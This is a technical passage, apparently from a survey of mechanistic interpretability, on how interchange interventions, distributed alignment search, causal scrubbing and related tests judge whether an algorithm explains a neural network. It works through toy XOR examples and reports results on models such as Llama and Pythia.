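If $d$ compares only the final outputs and is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, the error is 1 − IIA. A perfect IIA is therefore weaker than an exact abstraction. If an explanation includes a step that doesn't affect the output, IIA can't reveal that the network lacks that step. Also checking the intermediate steps would reveal it, but requires an explicit translation for each variable. An interchange intervention doesn't need this translation because it runs the same source input through both models, so the researcher doesn't have to specify which values of $h$ mean "carry".

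### Rotating the activations

A network may spread its carry over hundreds of neurons that also hold other information, and then no choice of whole neurons isolates it. Geiger and colleagues point out that earlier theories of abstraction couldn't handle this case, because they required each of the algorithm's variables to have network variables of its own. They solve this by translating the activations into new coordinates, swapping one of them, and translating back.

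The simplest such alignment map is a rotation. Suppose two neurons have values $(h_1, h_2)$, and the network stores a variable in their sum and something unrelated in their difference. The activation is (3, 1) on the base input, with sum 4 and difference 2, and (0, 2) on the source input, with sum 2 and difference −2. Copying only one neuron's value from the source changes both the sum and the difference. Rotating by 45 degrees gives one axis for the sum and another for the difference, so the researcher can take the sum from the source and keep the difference from the base. Rotating back gives (2, 0), which neither input produced.

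### Distributed alignment search

Researchers have to find the right rotation. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Stanford AI Lab's account of this line of work, which goes back to 2020, describes guessing the alignment as a clear limitation of the early methods. Researchers who test the wrong alignments can miss a structure that is there. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation through training instead. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, define it roughly as follows.

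The researcher supplies a trained network, an algorithm with a variable to look for, a place to look (usually one layer at one word), and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. The procedure is then:

1. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the output $y_i$ that each swap should produce.
2. Start with a random matrix $Q$, whose rows are perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space.
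3. For each pair, replace the part of the base activation that lies along these directions with the corresponding part of the source activation:
$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h(b_i) + Q^\top Q\,h(s_i).$$
4. Let the network finish its calculation, and measure how little probability it gives to the predicted output:
$$\ell(Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P\big(y_i \mid b_i,\, h \leftarrow h_{\text{new}}\big).$$
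5. Adjust $Q$ to lower this loss, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In the two-neuron example, $Q$ is the single row $(1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$, and the formula gives (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0), as before.

The last step is essential because DAS searches for directions that make the explanation look right. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* applies a version of DAS to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two limits. Several simple algorithms solve this task perfectly. For instance, one compares the price with each limit, and another measures its distance from the midpoint. The researchers trained a separate alignment for each of four candidate algorithms and compared their IIA on held-out examples.

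Testing on held-out pairs guards against an alignment that fits only its training pairs. This offers less protection when the alignment map is very flexible, because a powerful enough map can itself compute the variable.

### The MIB causal-variable track

The second track of *MIB* compares methods for finding a known variable. Entrants submit a transformation of the activations and specify which of the resulting coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. The organisers then calculate IIA using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

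The multiple-choice task shows how swaps can separate two closely related variables. The proposed algorithm first finds the *position* of the right answer and then looks up the *letter* at that position. Suppose the base question's options are labeled A, B, C and D, and the fourth is right. The source question's options are labeled P, Q, R and S, and the second is right. Swapping in the position from the source question should make the model answer B, and swapping in the letter should make it answer Q.

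These are the results for three variables in Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of the answer | Carry | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 (93) | 52 (66) | 69 (77) |
| Selected neurons | 57 (66) | 52 (64) | 64 (69) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 56 (66) | 41 (60) | 64 (73) |
| Whole activation | 49 (69) | 35 (46) | 52 (61) |

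DAS performed best overall, which is unsurprising because only DAS uses the algorithm to construct its directions. The neuron and autoencoder methods use it only to select from a fixed list of neurons or features. Autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary neurons.

The evidence is good for a position variable but poor for a carry variable. *MIB* describes the Llama results as only faint signs of success and those of a second model, Gemma-2-2B, as no better than chance. The difference may be partly because Llama represents a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma splits it into digits. It may be that neither model has a carry variable, or that they represent it in a form that no rotation can isolate. Even a successful swap could work through a carry feature that the model doesn't normally use. The test is useful because even an explanation as obvious as carrying can fail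 it.

A later entry to the shared task added non-linear functions to DAS during training. Arad and colleagues report that in Llama this raised the average IIA from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. On the carry, the simpler version of the method scored 53, against 54 for DAS. They warn that such flexible methods can potentially find any variable, including ones the model lacks, and ask for further checks before anyone treats the higher scores as discoveries about the model.

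### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents another test of whole algorithms. The test replaces activations in ways that should not matter if the explanation is correct. For example, if a component only represents whether a number is above 3, replacing its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 should not harm the network's performance. The test makes every kind of replacement that the explanation permits, all at once, and measures how well the network performs. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the aim as evaluating hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

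The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the explanation as a graph, in which each node is a step of the algorithm and each arrow shows which steps feed into which. Match every node to a part of the network.
2. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset.
3. Begin at the output and work backwards. For each part that feeds into the current one and has a node in the graph, pick another input on which that node has the same value as on the reference input. Use it to produce that part's activation.
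4. For the parts that the explanation leaves out, use activations from a random input.
5. Apply steps 3 and 4 again to whatever feeds into each matched part, until the inputs are reached. Then run the network on the resulting mixture and compare its output with the right answer for the reference input.
6. Repeat many times and average the loss.

Researchers then report the share of the loss recovered. The formula is the same as for replacement models, except that the baseline is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

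The XOR network is small enough to scrub by hand. Suppose again that it computes not-both, with one neuron for "a OR b" and another for "a AND b". If the explanation is also not-both, every replacement keeps both neurons at their original values, so the network is always right. Now suppose that the explanation is one-alone, with the first neuron as "a AND NOT b" and the second as "NOT a AND b". On the reference input (0, 0), both steps of this explanation are 0. The first step is also 0 on (1, 1), so the test may copy the first neuron's value from that input, where the neuron is actually 1. If the second neuron stays at 0, the network wrongly outputs 1. Over all the permitted replacements, the scrubbed network is right 61 per cent of the time. Shuffled answers would be right half the time, so the false explanation recovers only 22 per cent of the accuracy that shuffling destroys.

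Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or an average, because "this part doesn't matter" usually means that the network doesn't use the information in it. The network may still need the activation to be a normal size. Resampling keeps the normal range of values and removes only their connection with the current input.

### Balanced parentheses and induction

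Redwood Research tested the method on a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the explanation, two attention heads test whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third head tests whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative. The second test is needed for strings such as "())(", which passes the first test but is unbalanced because its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened.

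The explanation recovered 88 per cent of the loss with added detail about how the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent with detail about the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. Scores tend to fall as an explanation becomes more specific, because a more specific explanation permits more replacements. The full version combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

The figure of 72 per cent is difficult to interpret. The loss was 0.0003 for the intact network, 4.30 with shuffled answers and 1.22 for the scrubbed network. About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of the scrubbed network. Yet the scrubbed network was right 82 per cent of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time. Its loss is high despite this accuracy because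 the network is normally so confident that each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

The other application was to induction, in which a language model that has seen "Mary Smith" earlier in a text and now reads "Mary" predicts "Smith". The standard account of a two-layer model, which many people had found convincing, attributes this to a head that attends to a word whose predecessor matches the current word, using information from the layer below about which word came before. This account recovered only 35 per cent of the loss on text where induction is likely to help. The score helped the researchers improve the account. They revised it to let the head compare three words in a row instead of one, let more information through from the first layer, and account for three first-layer heads that attend to repeated words. The revised account recovered 86 per cent.

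Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later became much more pessimistic. In comments on the Redwood Research post, he wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". A score of about 95 per cent would have persuaded him that an explanation was basically correct, but he couldn't tell from the actual scores whether the explanations were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. The results helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability, and he came to doubt that anyone could produce a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. A commenter replied that explanations of toy networks for modular arithmetic held up quite well under scrubbing. Shlegeris now recommends judging methods by whether they help with some further task.

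### Where the two tests part

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both represent an explanation as a graph matched to parts of the network, and both replace activations with activations from other inputs. Both reject one-alone as an explanation of the not-both network. They also check only the output, so either can accept an explanation with invented steps if those steps don't affect the output.

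The main difference is that scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave every step of the algorithm unchanged, while an interchange intervention can also change a step to test whether the output changes as predicted. Scrubbing therefore gives a perfect score to the empty explanation that every component stores the entire input, because no two inputs then count as equivalent and nothing is replaced. Interchange interventions would expose this explanation, because the algorithm has to predict an output when one component holds a different input from the rest.

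Scrubbing is also stricter because, when a component feeds two later ones, it can send each of them an activation from a different input. An ordinary interchange intervention sends both the same activation. Scrubbing can therefore produce combinations of activations that interchange interventions on the original network cannot, and it may reject explanations that pass those interventions. However, the number of routes through the network, and therefore the computation the test requires, can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

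IIA checks each pair separately, but scrubbing compares average losses, so errors on different inputs can cancel out. If the network's loss is 0.1 on one input and 0.9 on another, and scrubbing swaps the two losses, the average is still 0.5 and the explanation recovers 100 per cent of the loss, although it is wrong about both inputs.

Scrubbing can pass false explanations for three other reasons:

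- *Correlated features.* If two features nearly always occur together in the dataset, mistaking one for the other costs little. An early explanation of the parentheses network omitted the check that the string starts with an open parenthesis, and it still recovered 88 per cent of the loss. Adding the check raised this to 93 per cent, but the lower score alone would hardly have told anyone that something was missing.
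- *Missing brakes.* A network may use a rule of thumb and have other components that hold it back when it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, the brakes only do harm. An explanation that omits them lets scrubbing disable them, and the improvement can hide other mistakes in the explanation.
- *Cancelled noise.* Suppose two unwanted contributions are always both +1 or both −1. Their sum has a variance of 4. If scrubbing samples them from separate inputs, the variance falls to 2, and the network may do better than the explanation deserves.

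As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If the proponent had left out mechanisms that inhibit the behaviour, the adversary could add them, and the proponent would have to account for the fall in the score. This seems a sensible safeguard, though it depends on how well the adversary searches.

### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

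If a causal test finds a variable that a network relies on, that variable should also help predict the network's behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find it. The best evidence for the causal standard comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested this idea. They took mechanisms that earlier work had proposed and verified, located the mechanisms' variables with DAS, and used them to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when the prompts changed.

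Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, transplants the variable from a new prompt into prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. In indirect object identification, for example, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the new prompt is about Mary and John, and the answer is the first name. The researchers copy this variable into a run about Anna and Paul, where the model should now answer "Anna". They do this with $k$ prompts, and their score for the new prompt $x$ is the share of transplants that work:

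$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i) = E_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(b_i)\big].$$

A low score suggests that the model hasn't computed the variable properly and so will probably get $x$ wrong. *Value probing*, which needs less computation, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and treats an uncertain reading as a sign of error.

The comparison methods were the model's confidence in its own words and probes trained to recognise right and wrong answers from other activations. The five tasks were indirect object identification, the price task, facts about cities (RAVEL), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), and an instruction-following task (UnlearnHP). Each task had two kinds of altered prompt, chosen because they made the model less accurate. These are the AUROC scores for one alteration of each task, where 0.5 is chance:

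| Task and alteration | Best confidence score | Probe at the prompt's last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City facts, different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction following, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

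Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten alterations, and it improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. It had no such lead on unaltered prompts. For prices, a probe at the last word scored 0.955 on unaltered prompts, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. Many activations are correlated with correct answers on familiar prompts, but few of these correlations hold when the prompt changes.

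Part of the advantage may come from the transplanting procedure rather than the choice of variable. A fairer test is to train the same kind of probe on different activations. Probes on the causal variables beat probes on the background activations for seven of the ten alterations, sometimes by a wide margin (0.862 to 0.597 for prices with typing errors). For the other three, they were about level or worse, with the largest deficit on reworded indirect-object prompts (0.665 to 0.749). The choice of variable therefore seems to matter, though less consistently than the headline result suggests.

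Huang and colleagues also found that variables with a higher IIA were generally better at predicting whether the model's answer would be correct, but this relation broke down as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors of correctness, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. When two locations have similar IIA, they suggest preferring the one that better predicts correctness.

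The method needs a known algorithm for the task, and its lead was small on exam questions, where the only known mechanism was the multiple-choice format. It can also depend on knowing how to extract the answer from the model's text. For prices in a different currency format, the score dropped from 0.856 to 0.624 when the researchers compared the model's opening words instead of the extracted answer. The method requires running the model on the new prompt before making a prediction, and it predicts only whether the answer is correct, not what a wrong answer will be.

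## Whether the tests single out one explanation

More than one explanation may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues call a set of criteria *identifiable* if exactly one explanation can meet it. They borrowed the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameter values.

Two different explanations can both be true if they concern different behaviours or describe the same behaviour at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail and either name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

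### Counting the explanations of one network

The network they trained on XOR has only six hidden neurons, so they could search it exhaustively. They used both of the approaches researchers usually take, which are to find a circuit and then interpret it, or to start with an algorithm and look for where in the network it might run.

| What they searched | What counted as a pass | Number of passes |
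|---|---|---|
| All circuits in the network | With everything else deleted, the circuit still computes XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates | The gates fit the neurons' activations | 535.8 per circuit, on average |
| Ways to place the steps of two candidate algorithms in the network | Swapping each step gives a perfect IIA | 159 |

They interpreted each circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they looked for cut-offs that divide its activations into a group representing 0 and a group representing 1, then listed the logic gates that would produce those values from the neurons before it. When several gates fitted, they followed up each one, so the possibilities multiplied. They found 45,543 interpretations across the 85 circuits, which is an undercount because the search ignored gates that several neurons compute together.

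In the search that started from algorithms, both candidate algorithms had placements in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Perfect IIA therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or where it was. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, since Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation.

### How many are real rivals

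These totals overstate the disagreement because many of the explanations hardly differ. The clearest evidence is Méloux and colleagues' list of all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network.

One neuron in this circuit has a high activation on (0, 0), a middling one on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a low one on (1, 1). The neuron computes "NOT (a AND b)" if the cut-off is below the middle value, and "NOT (a OR b)" if it is above. These are different readings of the neuron, but the 24 interpretations use only six sets of cut-offs. Interpretations with the same cut-offs assign the same 0s and 1s to every neuron on every input, and differ only in which gate they name.

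For example, a later neuron receives two signals, one read as "NOT (a AND b)" and the other as "NOT (a OR b)". It could be computing the OR of these signals or just copying the first. The two descriptions differ only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1, and no input to the network produces that combination. A researcher could force it by intervening, but this search didn't require explanations to hold under interventions.

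The search that started from algorithms was stricter. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a perfect placement in this network, and all four are versions of not-both, not one-alone. One pair differs only in using the negations of the intermediate steps, which amounts to swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the same neurons. The other pair adds a redundant step. In this network, the causal test did single out an algorithm, apart from differences that few researchers would care about.

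It didn't settle the location. The first hidden layer has three neurons, and "NOT (a AND b)" was always in the second. The "a OR b" step could be in either the first or the third. However, Méloux and colleagues define IIA by swapping one step at a time, and swapping two steps together would refute both placements. Suppose the first neuron has its value from (0, 1) and the other two have their values from (0, 0). There are two ways to bring this about:

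- Run the network on (0, 0) and copy the first neuron from (0, 1). If the first neuron holds "a OR b", the step changes to 1 and the output should be 1. This placement passed every single swap, so the network does output 1.
- Run the network on (0, 1) and copy the second and third neurons from (0, 0). If the third neuron holds "a OR b", the step changes to 0 and the output should be 0.

The activations are the same in both cases, so the output is 1 and the third-neuron placement is wrong. The same argument with the two neurons exchanged also refutes the first-neuron placement. The neurons may share the step, in which case a placement that assigns it to both could pass. It is unclear how many of the 159 placements in the original network would pass a test with double swaps.

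### Larger networks and several tasks

Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened both hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one interpretation. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network.

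Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. In networks trained to compute up to six logic gates at once from the same two inputs, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly up to four gates, then showed no clear change. The researchers had expected a fall, because a network trained on more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than their size suggests. No one can search a language model exhaustively to find out which effect is stronger.

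Méloux and colleagues found many circuits in one larger network, which they had trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers are only three neurons wide, and an exhaustive search of them found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers can continue through any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has one. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. That is reasonable, although the counts are little evidence of how many explanations a language model would have.

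### Matching any algorithm to any network

The searches above assigned each step to whole neurons, and distributed alignment search also allows rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

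1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
4. The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
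5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for language models with random weights, if calculations have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because some models may be unable to produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs something like a lookup table. Suppose a network computes XOR by the not-both algorithm, with two neurons in its hidden layer that together distinguish all four inputs. Someone claims that it really uses one-alone. They can make the claim pass as follows:

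1. Give each of the four inputs a code number. The alignment map translates the network's activations into two new coordinates and writes the current input's code in both.
2. Say that the first coordinate holds "a AND NOT b", which is 1 if the code is that of (1, 0) and 0 otherwise. Say that the second holds "NOT a AND b", which is 1 if the code is that of (0, 1) and 0 otherwise. Both steps now have the right value on every input.
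3. Run the network on (0, 0) and copy the first coordinate from (1, 1). The coordinates now hold two different codes, which never happens on an ordinary input, so the map can translate this combination back into any unused activations. One-alone predicts an output of 0, so choose activations that make the network output 0.
4. Do the same for the other eleven combinations of different codes.

The false explanation now passes every swap, including double swaps. In the full proof, Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction layer by layer. The map always has enough codes and unused activations because there are more real numbers than possible inputs, even if there are infinitely many inputs.

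We learn nothing from the match about how the network computes XOR, because whoever builds the map has to know in advance what the algorithm predicts for each swap and which activations make the network produce that output. They could build such a map for any other XOR algorithm.

### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: selections of whole neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can represent complicated non-linear functions. One task was to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether they are the same kind of pair, matched or mismatched. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results.

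With rotations, the IIA for this algorithm dropped substantially in the network's third layer, but with non-linear maps it did not. The choice of map could therefore change whether a researcher concluded that the layer still stored the two comparisons. Non-linear maps also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

IIA was lower for an algorithm whose only intermediate step is to store the first object, staying at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but it scored no more than 55 per cent on a training set of 1.28 million. The map that the theorem guarantees was probably too complex to learn.

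The tests on indirect object identification used Pythia language models and an algorithm with one intermediate step, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models that had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because these models violate the fifth assumption.

Sutter and colleagues then followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training, during which it began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. The most complex map, with eight layers, gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the map needed for a high IIA may therefore be more informative than the IIA itself. Researchers have not agreed on how to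 trade the two off, and they never settled the same question in an earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be.

### Prediction and control

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique if they are useful. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, which holds that an explanation should let people predict and control the model. They also compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. Physicists use both formulations, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

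The comparison holds only for explanations that agree on every intervention, which not-both and one-alone do not. Someone can use either explanation for the swaps on which they agree, but has to know which is right for any other swap. Similarly, both placements of "a OR b" are reliable for single swaps but wrong about some double swaps. The pragmatic reply therefore works for a stated set of interventions but gives no assurance about others, and safety researchers often want to intervene in ways that no one has tried.

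It is even weaker as a reply to the theorem. A lookup table gives perfect control over the cases it covers, but its predictions are correct because its builder entered the right answers, so it can't help a researcher who doesn't already have them.

### Triviality and generalisation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to an older problem in philosophy. Suppose a physical system runs a program whenever someone can pair the system's states, in order, with the program's states. A rock passes through a long series of physical states, and someone could pair these with the successive states of a word processor, so the rock would be running a word processor. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used "triviality arguments" of this kind against simple theories of what it takes to implement a computation.

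David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must correspond to the parts of the computation, and that their causal relations must match. Pairing successive states alone doesn't meet this requirement. The maps in the theorem do have matching causal relations, so Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

They accept its conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some reversible translation, and they are inclined to allow any translation. A researcher with the right translation could use it to change one step of the algorithm in the network while leaving the others alone. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should generalise, because researchers see only a small sample of what a model does and usually want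 to know how it will behave on other inputs or after more training.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can do the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, the same algorithm should work with arrows pointing up or down, as long as the child can tell them apart. A map that fits only the shapes and faces doesn't support that prediction. Geiger and colleagues expect an explanation to generalise when the algorithm's variables correspond to representations that the system uses, and they cite the success of causal variables in predicting errors on altered prompts.

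An experiment by Sutter and colleagues gives this reply some support. In their main tests on indirect object identification, training and test sentences could share names, and they could match the algorithm to the random model even on held-out sentences. When they tested on new names, they could no longer do so. With the trained model, IIA on the new names was still perfect for non-linear maps and reasonably high for rotations.

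Geiger and colleagues also write that the maps in these experiments were strikingly difficult to learn. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but other algorithms scored highly even on random networks. The difficulty of learning a map is therefore a weaker safeguard than testing the map on new kinds of input.

Generalisation tests rule out maps that have memorised their training data, but two different explanations may generalise equally well, as not-both and one-alone do. A failure can also be hard to interpret. For one of five Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point, Sutter and colleagues found no good map even with familiar names, and they suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough. Researchers must also decide how different the new inputs should be, because a map that works on new names might fail on a new sentence structure.

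### Restricting the map

The most direct remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This rules out the lookup table, because a rotation can't translate each combination of coordinates separately. Geiger and colleagues think the restriction makes some sense, because if a simple linear function can extract a piece of information, later parts of the network probably can too. Many neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they compare brain activity with computational models.

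Some networks store information non-linearly. In one study that Geiger and colleagues cite, small networks learned to repeat sequences of symbols by encoding each symbol in the direction of an activation and its position in the activation's size. No rotation isolates one position in such a code. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, but this may be partly because researchers have mostly used linear methods to look for variables.

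Sutter and colleagues call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables the network uses, while those who allow any map can find variables it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they see no way to avoid weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Even rotations, which are linear, sometimes gave an IIA higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so a linear map may itself supply part of the solution.

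Restricting the map doesn't make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements using only whole neurons, which is a tighter restriction than requiring the map to be linear. Separately, linear maps can select features that the model doesn't normally use. The argument for linear maps is that they make a causal test harder to pass, so a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is stronger evidence for the explanation.

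### When two explanations are the same

Some of the apparent rivals would no longer count as rivals if researchers had a rule for deciding when two explanations are equivalent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) provides one for concepts that a network represents with a block of several coordinates. Two researchers may find the same block but use different coordinates inside it. The rule specifies which changes of coordinates leave every possible explanation built on the blocks intact.

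They prove that the largest such class consists of reversible changes within each block, followed by any rearrangement of matching coordinates, as long as the labels move with them. Swapping 0 and 1 on a single neuron is one such change. By this rule, the two versions of not-both that differ only in negated steps are the same explanation.

Changes that mix blocks are different. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate blocks, each 0 or 1, and someone recodes them as

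$$y_1 = x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2.$$

The recoding loses no information, but setting $x_1$ to 0 now means making $y_1$ equal to $y_2$. The researcher can no longer set $x_1$ by giving one coordinate a fixed value, or read $x_1$ from one coordinate.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a circuit with a similar structure. One part compares the first pair of objects, and another calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. Under a suitable translation, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to set the algorithm's first comparison, a researcher has to fix one part of the circuit and also rewrite what the other part calculates. Geiger and colleagues accept that many people would deny that the circuit implements the algorithm, and attribute this to intuitions about good explanation. The block rule provides a more definite reason. The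 translation mixes the circuit's two parts, so a researcher can no longer intervene on one step of the algorithm by intervening on a single part of the circuit.

The rule works only after someone has chosen the blocks. If every neuron is its own block, the rule also excludes the rotations that distributed alignment search finds, since these mix neurons. Zaghw and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers all explanations built on the blocks, so a change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular explanation. In a small experiment with artificial data, they transferred interventions on blocks between independently trained networks and approximately preserved the intended effects. Their result helps compare explanations that share a set of blocks, but it can't show that the blocks are the right ones.

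Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead define equivalence through the networks that could implement an explanation. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This leads to a test of whether two models use the same algorithm, without anyone having to say what the algorithm is:

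1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm alone.
2. Take two variants of one model and one variant of the other. Check whether the first variant's activations are at least as close to its sibling's as to the other model's. The distance depends on how well a linear function can translate one set of activations into the other.
3. Do this once in each direction per round, for $n$ rounds, and let $s$ be the number of times the sibling was closer or tied.

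The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the models use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, so $s/n$ and the score are then both about 1. If the sibling is always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting networks. On indirect object identification, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found one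 circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

They present their definition as a response to Méloux and colleagues. They argue that if many explanations fit one circuit and many circuits fit one explanation, it makes more sense to compare whole sets of implementations than individual circuits. This should help with explanations that differ only in their labels. But not-both and one-alone are not equivalent by this definition, because some networks implement only one of them. A network that passes the tests for both belongs to both sets, so the researcher still doesn't know which algorithm describes it.

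The definition also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that with unrestricted maps the set of implementations becomes as large as possible, as the theorem implies, and membership is then almost uninformative. Their test on language models is also weakened by starting from circuits that earlier researchers had found. If several circuits fit a model, choosing a different one would change which components count as outside the circuit, which could change the variants and the score.

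The test may be most useful for extending an explanation from one model to another. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could study Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B, a much larger model that appears to use the same algorithm for this task. Any ambiguity in the explanation of the smaller model would carry over to the larger one.

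## Whether an intervention can create an effect the model does not use

Linear maps make a causal test harder to pass, but they don't guarantee that a successful swap worked through something the network uses. The swap can itself activate a pathway to the output that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The output then changes as the explanation predicts, even though the network doesn't normally compute its answers that way.

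### An effect made from two ineffective directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a mixture of two directions can change a model's output even when patching either one alone would not. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$. The first, $h_1$, is −1 or 1 depending on some feature of the input, but no later part of the network uses it. Makelov and colleagues call its direction *disconnected*. The second, $h_2$, is 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output, so they call its direction *dormant*.

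Let the activation be (−1, 0) on the base input and (1, 0) on the source input. Copying $h_1$ has no effect because nothing reads it, and copying $h_2$ has none because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation does nothing either. But the researcher can also patch along the diagonal, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2})$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h(b) + \big[v \cdot h(s) - v \cdot h(b)\big]\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1).$$

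Now $h_2$ is 1, a value it never has on an ordinary input, and the output changes. The two runs differ along the diagonal only because $h_1$ differs, but the patch writes that difference into both $h_1$ and $h_2$.

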